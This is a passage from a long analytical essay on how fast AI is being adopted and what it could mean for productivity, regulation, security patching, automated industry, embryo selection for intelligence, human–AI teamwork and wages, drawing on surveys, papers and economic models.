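The US Census Bureau regularly asks businesses whether they have used AI in the previous two weeks. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that 3.7 percent said yes in September 2023 and about 10 percent in late 2025. The bureau then broadened its question from "producing goods or services" to any business function, so later figures are not comparable with earlier ones. On the new question, the share rose from 17.3 percent in November 2025 to 24.6 percent in early October 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*.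 AI use was more common among large firms, averaging 40.7 percent across six surveys for firms with at least 250 employees and 23.3 percent for those with one to four, according to *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026).

Surveys of individuals give higher figures. Nordqvist (2026) reports in *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI* that 45.2 percent of employed adults used generative AI for work in May 2026, up from 40.7 percent six months earlier. Near-daily use is rising much faster. Edelman found in *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled* that the share of adults who use AI at least six days a week rose from 8 percent in March 2026 to 19 percent in August.

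The table converts these figures into the speed $b$ of the logistic curve that Griliches fitted to hybrid corn. It uses only the first and last figure in each series and assumes a ceiling of 100 percent.

| Group | Start | End | Speed per year | Years from 10 to 90 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US firms, old question | 3.7% | about 10% | 0.5 | 9 |
| US firms, new question | 17.3% | 24.6% | 0.5 | 9 |
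| Workers using generative AI for their jobs | 40.7% | 45.2% | 0.4 | 12 |
| Adults using AI at least six days a week | 8% | 19% | 2.4 | 2 |

American firms are adopting AI about as fast as Alabama's farmers adopted hybrid corn, and half as fast as Iowa's did. At that speed, 90 percent of firms would be using it in 2033. The speed is about the same on both survey questions, although the leading models were improving faster during the second period. So there is no sign yet that faster progress in AI makes firms adopt it sooner. These estimates are rough, since each rests on two survey results and adoption may level off well below 100 percent.

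Near-daily use is spreading more than four times as fast as use by firms, but two polls five months apart can't show how long this will last. The guide describes an earlier surge that soon faded, with ChatGPT reaching 100 million users in about two months but apparently needing another year to reach 200 million. Nearly a year after "thinking" models became available in ChatGPT, fewer than 1 percent of its users chose one on any given day.

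### Many users, few hours

Most AI users use it for only a small share of their work, which user counts don't show. Nordqvist reports that generative AI accounted for 6.3 percent of work hours in May and saved time equal to 2.2 percent of work hours. On these figures, people now do in 100 hours what would take 102.2 hours without AI. If a perfect AI system reduced the 6.3 hours to zero, they could do the same work in 93.7 hours, a gain of about 9 percent over working without AI. A larger gain would require them to use AI for more of their work.

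AI is spreading faster than electricity did, even when measured by hours. Electric motors took about 18 years from the first power stations to supply nearly 5 percent of factory power, while generative AI reached 6.3 percent of work hours three and a half years after ChatGPT's release. If AI kept spreading five times as fast as electricity did, it would account for half of all work hours by about 2030. The comparison depends heavily on the starting dates, since research on language models began long before ChatGPT.

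Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Although 69 percent of their firms used AI, nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. The executives themselves used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week. They forecast that over the next three years productivity would rise by 1.4 percent and employment would fall by 0.7 percent, while employees expected employment to rise by 0.5 percent.

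### The effect on output

Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, estimates that the rapid construction of data centres for AI has raised American GDP by only about 0.3 percent, or 0.6 percent including the accompanying stock-market boom. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centres and their equipment was 1.3 percent of GDP above its earlier trend, but about three quarters of that extra spending went to imports, which do not add to GDP.

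Furman's estimate covers what companies spend on building AI, not what people produce by using it, so it is weak evidence about adoption. Feng's *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* (2026), an article from the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports his more relevant view of productivity. Furman said in July that AI might have added about half a percentage point to productivity in total since 2019. He expected annual labour productivity growth to rise from about 1.5 percent to 2.5 percent, not to the 10 percent some in Silicon Valley imagine. Output per hour would double in 28 years at 2.5 percent and in about seven at 10 percent.

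Four economists at the Federal Reserve reached a similar conclusion about the present. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), they attribute the recent rise in American productivity growth mostly to causes that predate generative AI. They also think AI will probably have large and lasting effects later.

Furman's description of individual firms suggests how that could happen. Some are less productive for now because they hired people to look for uses of AI who have not found any yet. Most have not adopted it on a large scale. Perhaps a tenth have worked out how to use it and gained a great deal. If the rest copied that tenth, productivity could rise substantially even if the models did not improve. The small effect so far is good evidence that adoption has been slow, but adoption may not stay slow.

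### Waiting for permission and repairs

Governments can choose to shorten legal delays. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026) describes a scheme that began on 5 October and lets an AI system from Nolla Health prescribe acne treatments without a doctor's visit. The system can prescribe only from a short list of topical treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

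Progress through these stages depends on the number of patients, not on elapsed time. The system would reach the last stage in 50 days with 10 patients a day, or in five days with 100. But if regulators restarted the count for every new model, and Nolla changed models every two months, a service with five patients a day would never reach the last stage. Counting patients also works better for acne than for heart disease. A skin cream's effects appear within weeks, but it may take years to learn whether the right people are getting a drug that prevents heart attacks.

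Computer security has a different delay, because AI now finds flaws faster than people can fix them. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* reports that more than 100,000 had been recorded that year by mid-November, and that the security firm VulnCheck credits AI with most of the increase. Anthropic keeps a public list of flaws that AI has found. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026), VulnCheck counted 217 flaws on the list that had been fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers but that had no fix yet, which means only about 4 percent of the combined total had been fixed.

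AI that finds more flaws would make this queue longer. If AI reports 100 flaws a week and maintainers fix 20, the queue grows by 80 a week, and doubling the reports raises that to 180. Large companies can move faster. Microsoft fixed over 1,400 flaws in October, more than in any earlier full year (Krebs on Security, *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws*, 2026). But Microsoft has paid staff and controls its own code, while volunteers maintain much of the software that everyone else relies on. The queue would shrink if maintainers let AI write, test and install the repairs, and a similar reply applies to the case for slow adoption more generally.

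### AI as its own adopter

Almost every delay so far has come from people having to learn, reorganise or decide. A capable enough AI system could do much of this itself.

Companies that develop AI can use a new model in their own research before they release it, so the feedback loop in AI research could run at full speed while the rest of the economy was still learning to use older products. Slow adoption could still interrupt the loop by cutting off its money. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, reports that capital spending by Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Alphabet will probably exceed $800 billion in 2026, which for the first time would be more than their operations bring in. These companies increasingly depend on outside investors, who may lose patience if customers are slow to appear. This risk matters less if most of the progress comes from better software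 rather than more chips.

Outside these companies, AI agents could remove the need to train staff. A Kansas farmer and his neighbours each had to plant a trial plot, whereas once one agent has learned to prepare a tax return, its owner can run thousands of copies with the same skill. An agent that could do an accountant's whole job would also fit into a firm's existing structure as a new employee does, so the firm would not have to redesign its work around a tool.

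Firms that refuse to change may also lose their customers. Suppose an established accounting firm needs five years to reorganise around AI, while a new firm uses agents from its first day and charges half as much. The lag then depends on how soon clients switch, and they might do so at the end of the tax year. During electrification, a newcomer had to raise money for a factory before it could compete this way.

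There is little evidence that AI agents are widely replacing the people who now slow adoption down. Kemp (2026), in *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*, reports that frequent users spend less time searching and writing, but most see no change in how much they collaborate or how much mental effort their work takes. So they mostly use AI as a tool within their old jobs. Agents would have to handle the open-ended parts of those jobs before they could replace the people doing them. Even then, someone would have to give an agent access to, say, a client's bank records and accept responsibility for its mistakes.

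### Factories that build factories

Agents can only do work that happens on a computer. For the rest, the argument is that robots could build more robots. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar call this an industrial explosion, in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), and expect it to have three stages:

- AI directs human workers. Someone with little training could assemble a complex machine by following instructions through an earpiece, and physical output might rise tenfold within a few years.
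- Robots replace the workers. Factories, mines and power plants then produce everything needed for more factories, mines and power plants, and the whole system doubles about once a year.
- Machines build things atom by atom. Such machines might eventually copy themselves within days or weeks, as some organisms do.

The second stage requires no new physical technology, only AI that can do all the thinking. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* reaches the same doubling time of about a year from American input-output tables, which record what every industry buys from every other. From these, one can calculate how much steel, electricity and machinery it takes to make a robot, and how much more of each it takes to make those inputs. Economies normally grow far more slowly, partly because people consume most of what they produce and the number of workers rises slowly. An automated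 economy could put nearly all its output into expansion and would build its own workers.

In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and the philosopher William MacAskill discuss why the case for self-improvement may be stronger in physical industry than in software. One reason is that research gets harder as the easy ideas run out, while the second robot factory is no harder to build than the first.

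Growth of this kind would be easy to overlook at first. Suppose automated industry makes up 1 percent of the economy and doubles every year, while everything else grows by 3 percent a year. Automated industry would make up only 7 percent of the economy after three years, but more than half after seven.

### Physical limits

An industrial explosion can go no faster than its slowest essential input allows. If the number of robots could double every year but the supply of copper doubled only every five, copper would soon limit how fast the number of robots could grow, unless engineers found a way to use less of it. Mines, power lines and chip factories all take years to build today.

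AI companies already face such limits. Van Nieuwerburgh finds that access to power, transmission lines and suitable sites has become as important to expanding AI as better models and chips. A data-centre campus that uses one gigawatt, about as much as a large nuclear reactor produces, costs about $41 billion. He expects the United States to complete 183 gigawatts of data-centre capacity by 2032, at an average cost of about 3.6 percent of GDP a year once later projects are included. That would be a larger share than the country spent on its canals, railways or highways, but construction would still be far slower than in an industrial explosion.

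The Earth also limits how large industry can grow. People use about 20 terawatts of energy, and about 174,000 terawatts of sunlight reach the Earth, so energy use could double only 13 times before it matched all of that sunlight. This would take 13 years at one doubling a year, or three months at one a week. Long before then, the waste heat would make the planet uninhabitable. The limit rules out endless growth on Earth, but it leaves room for industry to grow several hundredfold, which is more than enough to transform people's lives.

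*Toward deep automation* cautions that machines can make more machines without large numbers of humanoid robots. People in factories mostly contribute their eyes, brains and hands, and AI could replace these with cameras, software and specialised equipment. The number of robots would then be a poor measure of how far automation had gone.

### Which lags would survive

| Source of delay | What sets its length | If AI did the work |
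|---|---|---|
| Learning to use a new tool | Human practice | Mostly disappears |
| Reorganising a firm | Existing staff, habits and buildings | Shrinks, because new firms can start without them |
| Constructing power plants, mines and factories | Labour, materials and machinery | Shrinks, but never to zero |
| Testing on living things | How fast bodies and crops respond | Mostly survives, though simulation may replace some tests |
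| Permission and liability | Legislatures, courts and regulators | Survives for as long as people insist on deciding |

The first two delays depend on human adopters, and they account for much of the forty years that factories took to electrify. A singularity could therefore make the history of technology a poor guide to how fast software spreads through offices. That history would be a better guide in medicine, where a five-year study of a drug's side effects takes five years however clever the researchers are.

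The legal delay is the hardest to predict because governments choose it. A parliament could require a human signature on every prescription for a century, or drop the requirement within a week in an emergency. One country's caution also does little to slow the others. Davidson and MacAskill consider whether authoritarian governments would have a structural advantage in an industrial explosion, and whether they could lose the race for advanced AI but still achieve industrial dominance. If a rival's industry doubled every year, a country that spent two years on planning permission would have a quarter of the industry it might have had.

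Faster progress would also make the same approval delay harder to defend, because the systems in hospitals would fall further behind the best ones available. Patients who could get a better diagnosis from their phones than from their hospital would have a strong reason to demand faster approval or to stop waiting for it.

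## Whether human enhancement could keep up

The fourth premise of the larger argument is that outcomes depend on machine ability and no longer on human ability. This premise would fail if people could raise their own abilities about as fast as machines improve. The best-studied way to attempt this is to select embryos for intelligence, since companies already sell the service and the likely gain can be estimated with fairly simple statistics.

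### The best of ten embryos

In vitro fertilisation (IVF) usually produces several embryos. A laboratory can test a few cells from each and calculate a polygenic score, which adds up the small effects of thousands of genetic variants to predict a trait. In *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014), Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom estimated that the highest-scoring of ten embryos would have an IQ 11.5 points higher, on average, than one chosen at random, or about three quarters of a standard deviation. The abstract, which MIRI's *New Paper* reproduces, describes the likely effect on society over 50 years as significant but probably not drastic.

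The estimate is the product of two numbers:

$$\text{average gain} = i_n \times s$$

Here $s$ is the standard deviation of predicted IQ among one couple's embryos, which Shulman and Bostrom took to be 7.5 points. The factor $i_n$ is how many standard deviations the highest of $n$ random draws from a bell curve lies above the average. The last column of the table uses 4.65 points for $s$, the value that recent figures from the American company Nucleus Genomics imply.

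| Embryos | $i_n$ | Gain in IQ points if $s$ = 7.5 | Gain in IQ points if $s$ = 4.65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 4.2 | 2.6 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 8.7 | 5.4 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 11.5 | 7.2 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 18.8 | 11.7 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 24.3 | 15.1 |

Each extra embryo helps less than the one before. The hundredth has only a 1 in 100 chance of being the best so far, and if it is, it is usually only slightly better than the previous best. The value of $s$ is small because siblings inherit their genes from the same two parents, and because thousands of small genetic effects mostly cancel out.

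The writer Gwern redid the calculation with 2016 data in *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*. Common genetic variants accounted for at least a third of the variation in intelligence scores. About half of that variation occurs between siblings, so even a genetic score that captured all of it would have a standard deviation among siblings of $s = 15\sqrt{0.33/2}$, or 6.1 points, and selecting the best of ten embryos would gain about 9 points. With the best genetic score available in 2016, the gain would have been about 3 points. Real patients would have gained far less, because they typically have about five embryos, and the best one may not survive freezing or may fail to implant. Gwern estimated gains of 0.39 and 0.68 points for two groups of IVF patients.

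### Screening, editing and implants in 2026

Scores have improved since then. Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ* reports that Nucleus expects a spread of 14.3 IQ points between the highest- and lowest-scoring of ten embryos. The expected gain from choosing the highest-scoring embryo over an average one is 7.2 points, enough for an otherwise average child to outscore 68 percent of people.

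Nobody has yet followed children selected as embryos for high predicted IQ to see whether they score higher on IQ tests. Nucleus tested its model on about 40,000 siblings of European ancestry, and the model explained about 19 percent of the variation in cognitive ability within families. At that accuracy, the sibling with the higher predicted score would have the higher IQ about 64 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance.

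The claimed average is plausible. *Interpreting Polygenic Prediction of Cognitive Ability* (2026) compared 4,642 British and 736 American sibling pairs and found an association of about 0.45 between a genetic score and general ability, after correcting for errors in short tests. That association also implies a gain of about 7 points from ten embryos, though the effect was a third weaker among African Americans. A more sceptical article, The Infinitesimal's *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, simulates choosing among ten embryos for a trait with a within-family heritability of only 0.14. For IQ, that assumption would limit the gain to about 6 points even if the genetic score were perfect.

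Selling the service is more controversial. In September an American advertising body recommended that Nucleus change or drop some of its claims, because the company had not shown that it could identify which embryo would have the highest adult IQ. Nucleus said it would appeal. ASRM (2025), the main American society for reproductive medicine, concluded that screening embryos for conditions involving many genes was unproven and should not yet be a clinical service. Its ethics committee ruled out selection for nonmedical traits in *Use of preimplantation genetic testing for polygenic disorders (PGT-P)* (2025).

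Between Gwern's estimate for 2016 and Nucleus's for 2026, the expected gain from selecting the best of ten embryos rose by about 4 IQ points, or 0.03 standard deviations a year. At that rate, people in Sparrow's enhanced rat race would stay competitive for about three decades. But the improvement cannot last long, since selecting among ten embryos with even a perfect polygenic score would add only about 9 to 11.5 points.

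Editing could in principle go further. According to *Embryo Editing*, editing does not depend on having many embryos to choose from, and losing one embryo matters less if the others carry the same edits. In June 2026 a team led by Dieter Egli at Columbia University reported changing single DNA letters in human embryos without cutting through both strands. *Base Editing Rewrites Embryo Genomes Precisely* (Palmgren, 2026) notes that the method avoided the large chromosomal damage common in earlier work, but that some embryos ended up with a mixture of edited and unedited cells, and some edits landed in the wrong place. Egli says the technique isn't ready for reproductive use, according to *Optimized Offspring* (D'Agostino, 2026).

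The team changed two genes linked to disease (Center for Genetics and Society). Raising intelligence would mean changing far more, and researchers would first have to find out which variants cause the differences that scores only predict. Companies are also starting with disease. Origin Genomics, a New York startup, wants to show that the benefits of repairing disease-causing genes in embryos outweigh the risks (Stein, 2026, *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe*).

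A more powerful method, iterated embryo selection, is still theoretical. Scientists would turn cells from the best embryos into eggs and sperm, combine these into new embryos, and repeat this several times before any child was born. EA Forum's *Iterated embryo selection* describes possible gains of several standard deviations. The method requires making eggs and sperm from stem cells, among other steps, and the article gives a median forecast of 2033 for the first live birth from such an egg or sperm. Iterated selection would fit many generations of breeding into perhaps a year or two, but the resulting children would still take two decades to grow up.

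Brain implants do not require waiting for a child to grow up, but the best-known trials have tried to restore lost abilities rather than add new ones. *A high-performance speech neuroprosthesis* (Willett et al., 2023) describes an implant that turned the attempted speech of a woman with motor neurone disease into text at 62 words a minute. That was a major achievement for someone who could no longer speak clearly, but ordinary conversation is more than twice as fast. At roughly 10 bits a word, the implant carried about 10 bits a second. In 1993 Vinge thought that 100 bits a second would greatly help people who had had strokes, and that a connection to the optic nerve might carry a million bits a second.

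### A child conceived now

Even if a genetic edit were perfectly safe, the child would have to grow up before starting work. A child conceived in December 2026 will be born around September 2027 and turn 22 in 2049. If AI developers release a new generation of models every year, this child will start work alongside models more than twenty generations newer than those at conception.

Recent forecasts put advanced AI much earlier. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030. Patel says that earlier in the year the estimate would have been at least most of a decade. Two weeks later, on Patel's podcast episode *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Ege Erdil gave 2040 as a median date for full automation. Erdil put the chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI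 better than any human expert before 2029 at about 20 percent, and Daniel Kokotajlo put it above 50 percent.

To see what such dates mean for an enhancement, suppose that full automation is equally likely in every future year in which it has not yet happened, and that people stop competing for jobs on ability once it arrives. With a median of 2040, the chance that it still hasn't arrived then halves every 14 years from 2026:

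$$S(t) = 2^{-(t-2026)/14}$$

In 2049 this chance is 32 percent. Adding up the chances over a 40-year career gives 5.6 expected years of work before automation. The table repeats the calculation for other median dates, using an invented value of $5,000 a year for the child's advantage over rivals while ability still decides who gets the work. The values are not discounted for the long wait.

| Median date of full automation | Chance it has not arrived by 2049 | Expected working years before it, child conceived now | Competitive value to the child | Expected working years before it, adult starting now |
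|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 2% | 0.1 | $500 | 5.8 |
| 2040 | 32% | 5.6 | $28,000 | 17.4 |
| 2060 | 63% | 17.1 | $86,000 | 27.4 |
| 2100 | 81% | 26.9 | $134,000 | 33.4 |
| Never | 100% | 40 | $200,000 | 40 |

D'Agostino reports that a plan from Nucleus combining IVF and embryo screening costs about $40,000. On these assumptions, parents who bought it only to give a child a competitive advantage would lose money if the median date were before about 2043.

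The result also depends on how the possible dates are spread around the median. Erdil's median of 2040 is compatible with any chance between 0 and 50 percent that automation will not have arrived by 2049, so the child could expect anywhere from 0 to 20 useful years. An adult who starts work now can expect about three times as many useful years as the child if the median is 2040, and over 50 times as many if it is 2030. The prospect of automation therefore weakens the competitive case for embryo selection far more than it weakens the case for a drug that works immediately.

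Companies sell embryo screening partly by appealing to competition. *Is Your Embryo Harvard Material?* (Fechtel, 2026) argues that startups such as Herasight put pressure on parents to help their children compete from the first moments of life. A parent who expects automation by 2040 has much less reason to give in to that pressure.

An enhancement's absolute benefits, such as better health or the pleasure of a good memory, remain when a machine takes the child's job. *What Genetic Testing Can (and Cannot) Do* (Porneso, 2026) describes tests for single-gene conditions such as sickle-cell disease, which causes infections and bouts of severe pain. If avoiding such a disease were worth $1,000 a year for 80 years, the benefit would be $80,000 in every row of the table. AI could reduce this benefit by finding a cure, but the person would then be healthy either way.

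### Amplifying people instead of replacing them

Vinge thought people might be able to keep up with machines. He distinguished artificial intelligence from "intelligence amplification", which includes better interfaces, networks and eventually direct links to the brain. He thought amplification was very likely an easier way to reach superhuman intelligence, because evolution had already solved the hardest problems in building a mind. He wrote in 1993 that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably already get top marks on any written intelligence test.

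His example also shows the argument's weakness. The person and the workstation make a good team only while each can do something the other can't. If the workstation could get top marks alone, adding the PhD wouldn't raise the score.

In *The Biointelligence Explosion*, the philosopher David Pearce (2012) expects biological enhancement to speed up. He concedes that editing embryos would raise intelligence only over hundreds or thousands of years. He puts more hope in adults who edit their own genes, use their improved minds to design better edits, and repeat the process. Narrow AI, which is good at particular tasks, would simulate each change before anyone tried it. Pearce expects people to eventually have chips in their bodies and brains, and he thinks humanity is more likely to merge with AI than to be replaced by it.

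Pearce gives an example of how hard gene editing could be. Scientists gave mice extra copies of a gene involved in learning, and the mice learned better but also became more sensitive to pain. A person with the same edit might add a second one to dull the pain, which could have side effects of its own. He admits that proper trials of radical enhancements would take decades and that ethics committees would probably reject most of them, but in his scenario biohackers would go ahead without permission.

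AI could speed up the research. If designing an embryo edit took five years and growing up took twenty, AI that made the design work ten times as fast would cut the total from 25 years to 20.5. The proportional gain is larger for adults. If an adult edit took five years to design and two to test, the same speedup would cut the total from seven years to 2.5. Adult enhancement is therefore the better candidate for keeping up, if an edit can reach enough brain cells to make a difference.

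But the same AI would probably speed up AI research too, and Pearce himself notes that people can copy software without limit and edit and test it easily. His scenario requires AI that is good enough to help redesign a brain but remains too narrow to outperform one. MIRI, a research institute concerned with the risks of advanced AI, adds that a smarter generation might make AI safer but might also build powerful AI sooner.

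Merging with machines avoids some of these problems, because the machine half can improve as fast as AI does. Whether human differences would still matter depends on how the two halves combine. Suppose an enhanced lawyer's work is worth 1.1, an unenhanced lawyer's is worth 1, and both use the same AI system. If the AI adds 100 to the work of each, the totals are 101.1 and 101, and the enhanced lawyer leads by only 0.1 percent. If the AI instead multiplies the work of each by 100, the totals are 110 and 100, so the lead is still 10 percent and enhancement becomes more valuable as AI improves.

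### What happened in chess

In 1993 Vinge suggested letting teams of people and computers enter chess tournaments. In 1998, a year after losing to IBM's Deep Blue, Garry Kasparov played a match against Veselin Topalov in which each could consult a computer. Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 in ordinary rapid chess a month earlier, but the computer-assisted match ended 3–3. In *The Chess Master and the Computer* (2010), Kasparov explained that the computers had cancelled out his advantage in calculating tactics.

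For a while, human ability still affected who won at chess, but skill at working with computers mattered more than skill at the game. In 2005, two American amateurs using three computers won an open online tournament ahead of grandmasters who also had computers. Kasparov credited their skill at directing the machines and checking one against another. Teams of humans and computers also beat the strongest computers playing alone.

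The advantage did not last, though there is no agreed date for its end. By the second half of the 2010s, a person who overruled a top chess program in a game at normal speed was much more likely to replace a good move with a worse one than to find a better one. In correspondence chess, where players can use programs and take days over a move, nearly all games at the highest level now end in draws.

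Teams of humans and chess computers had an advantage over computers alone for roughly twenty years after Deep Blue's victory. If parents in 1997 had chosen an embryo for its talent at working with chess computers, the child would have grown up just as that talent stopped being useful.

Human chess nevertheless thrived. Chess.com passed 100 million members in 2022, and spectators still follow the world championship between two people. Players train with programs, but organisers ban them during games. If a drug raised a grandmaster's rating by 50 points, the expected score against a previously equal human would rise from 50 to 57 percent, enough to change who wins tournaments. Against a program rated 800 points above the grandmaster's original rating, it would rise from 1.0 to 1.3 percent, which would make almost no difference. The fourth premise can therefore be true of the strongest chess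 without being true of tournaments between people.

Chess competitions have a reason to exclude machines, because fans would not pay to watch a grandmaster read out a computer's moves. Most employers have no such reason, since a client who wants a sound contract usually doesn't care whether a person wrote it.

### Teams in other work

In other fields, adding a person to an AI system has often made the results worse. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Teams gained when the person was better than the AI at the task and lost when the AI was better. They also did better at creating content than at making decisions.

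In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh and colleagues asked 50 doctors to work through difficult cases. Those who could use GPT-4 had a median score of 76 percent, against 74 percent for those with only their usual resources. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the second group. The doctors with GPT-4 gained little from a system that diagnosed better than they did. Doctors with enhanced memory might have ignored its advice just as often, and training in when to trust the system could have helped more than the enhancement.

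These experiments used older models on short, well-defined tasks, so they may overstate how often people get in the way in longer work. At Google DeepMind, for example, most code changes still needed a person's help in October 2026. Patel expects superintelligence by 2030, but says in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) that current models are less productive because they lack basic learning abilities. An employee who has spent ten years with the same clients knows things that a model starting afresh each morning does not. Better memory or judgement could increase that employee's contribution, but only until models can learn the same things on the job.

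## What people would still compete for

Even if all four premises were true, people would stop competing only if there were enough of everything they want, including things they want because others lack them.

Sparrow's argument about the enhanced rat race assumes that social relations stay competitive. He concedes that they might not after a singularity, since people who write about it generally expect it to bring a "post-scarcity" society, in which people could have as much as they wanted of most goods with little or no work. Short of a singularity, he thinks recent history gives reason to expect competition to continue. Technology had made most people much better off, yet wealthy Californians could expect to live about twice as long as poor people in sub-Saharan Africa, governments were winding back welfare programmes, and competition for money and status was as widespread as ever.

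That history comes from economies in which most goods were scarce, so we can't use it to predict what would happen if they were not. The answer depends on the kind of good.

### Goods that machines can make cheaply

The argument that competition will end is strongest for material goods. Suppose a clinic has $5,000 to treat 80 patients, who each need one dose of a drug that costs $100. It can treat only 50 of them, and 30 go without. If machines cut the price to $1 a dose, the clinic can treat everyone for $80, and the patients no longer compete for the drug.

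A drug that costs $1 to make can still sell for $100 if one company owns the patent. Abundance may also reach some countries decades before others. In *The Transhuman Security Dilemma*, the political scientist McIntosh (2010) thinks new manufacturing technology is unlikely to spread far and fast enough to make fighting over resources a waste of effort.

Wealth per person also depends on population. If output and the number of consumers both grow a thousandfold, the average consumer is no richer. Human populations grow too slowly for this to happen quickly, but software can multiply much faster.

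### Wages when machines are better at everything

Economists have a standard reason to expect people to keep working even if machines do every job better. The table shows what a machine and a person can each produce in an hour, ignoring the cost of ingredients.

| | Contracts per hour | Meals per hour | Contracts given up for each meal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | 100 | 20 | 5 |
| Person | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |

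The machine is better at both tasks, but its advantage is much smaller in cooking. If a person spends ten hours cooking 20 meals, the machine gains a free hour, in which it can write 100 contracts. The person could have written only 10 contracts in those ten hours, so both sides gain if the person cooks and receives something worth between 10 and 100 contracts in return. Economists say that the person has a comparative advantage in cooking.

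In *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, Benzell and Fradkin describe a popular version of this argument, in which people are to advanced AI as ants are to people. Even then, people might have something to trade, because time the AI spends on work people could do is time it can't spend on anything else.

The weakness of the argument is that a worthwhile trade may not pay a person enough to live on. The machine's owner can buy a second machine instead of hiring someone, which limits what a person can earn. If an hour of machine time costs $100 and the machine cooks 20 meals in that hour, each meal costs $5, so nobody will pay a person who cooks two meals an hour more than $10 an hour. As machine time gets cheaper, this limit falls.

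| Cost of a machine hour | Highest hourly wage | Price of a meal | Left over from a ten-hour day after three meals |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $10 | $5 | $85 |
| $20 | $2 | $1 | $17 |
| $1 | $0.10 | $0.05 | $0.85 |

An hour's wage buys two meals in every row, because the machines that push down wages also push down the price of food. But some things, such as land, may not get cheaper. If the land under the worker's home costs $10 a day to rent, the worker can afford it in the first two rows but not in the third. Cheap machines can therefore push wages below subsistence only if people need something that machines can't make cheap.

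### Restrepo's economy after AGI

The economist Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, reaches a similar result in a general model. It describes an economy with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning that people know how to do every kind of valuable work with enough computing power. In the long run, a worker can earn at most

$$\text{wage} = A \times C$$

where $C$ is the computing power needed to replace an hour of the worker's labour and $A$ is the value of what one more unit of computing power would produce. If replacing an hour of nursing takes 50 units and each unit could produce $0.40 of other goods, a nurse can earn up to $20 an hour.

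Restrepo explains why no essential task would stay entirely with people, even though comparative advantage seems to suggest that some would. The supply of computing power keeps growing while the number of people does not. If machines drafted contracts and only people cooked, there would be more and more contracts for each meal. Eventually it would be worth using machines to cook as well.

Restrepo calls work a bottleneck if the economy can't keep growing without more of it, as with energy production. Machines eventually do all bottleneck work, with or without people working alongside them. People may keep some "supplementary" work, such as hospitality, crafts and live performance, which doesn't have to expand for the economy to keep growing. They keep it because it pays them less than automating it would cost.

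Total wages do not fall in this model. Any group of workers could set up a zone without AGI and produce what they produced before, so the rest of the economy must offer workers as a whole at least that much. But their share of income shrinks towards zero. If all human work is equivalent to 10 units of computing power and computers supply another 10, workers receive at most half of all income. Once computers supply 990 units, workers receive at most 1 percent.

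Restrepo cites estimates of $10^{21}$ operations a second for all of today's computers and $10^{16}$ to $10^{18}$ for a human brain. For a population of eight billion, computing power would have to double 23 to 30 times to limit labour's share to 1 percent. Fewer doublings could be enough if better software did a person's work with fewer operations than a brain uses.

The guarantee about wages fails if production also needs something else in limited supply. People in a zone without AGI would need farmland, and operators of data centres or solar farms might outbid them for it. Restrepo expects this problem to be limited because AGI would also help to expand the supply of land and energy, and notes that the total of wages and returns to land would still rise. But people who own no land could become poorer. If wages fell from 60 to 20 while land rents rose from 10 to 60, the total would rise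 from 70 to 80, but a tenant who lived on wages would lose two thirds of their income.

Restrepo's model assumes that computing power grows at a fixed rate, so its economy grows exponentially without a singularity, even when AI does the science. If the economy instead spent a fixed share of its output on chips of constant price, the same equations would produce a mathematical singularity, because better technology would raise spending on chips, and the added chips would improve technology further. Labour's share would go to zero in both cases, but it could do so much sooner in the second.

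The effect on workers also depends on what holds back automation. If it is a shortage of computing power, workers move gradually from one task to another. If it is the software, which is more likely when computing power is plentiful, each breakthrough can suddenly cut some people's wages, while others earn large temporary premiums for work that machines still can't do. People might then compete harder than ever for the remaining jobs just before human ability stopped mattering in most of them.

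### Work that people want a person to do

Some customers may insist on a human. Restrepo allows for this preference but assumes that enough computing power can make up for the missing human touch. Few parents would refuse a much better doctor for their sick child just because the doctor was a machine.

The assumption is less convincing when the person is part of what the customer buys. People who go to hear a particular singer don't want a perfect imitation, and chess fans still watch people play, even though computers are better. If the audience became a hundred times richer and kept spending 1 percent of its income on human performers, the performers' total pay would also rise a hundredfold. Human ability, including enhanced ability, would still decide who got the work. There might not be much of this work, though, and popular performers can each serve millions.

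### Hanson's copied minds

In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson considers a world in which the machines are people, or at least copies of them. Engineers have learned to scan human brains and run them as software. Hanson calls the results "ems", short for emulations.

If an em earns $5 an hour and costs $1 an hour to run, making another is profitable. Copying continues until the growing supply of ems pushes wages down to roughly the cost of running one. An unmodified human can't live on a wage that covers only a little hardware and electricity, so Hanson expects people to depend on investments, pensions or charity.

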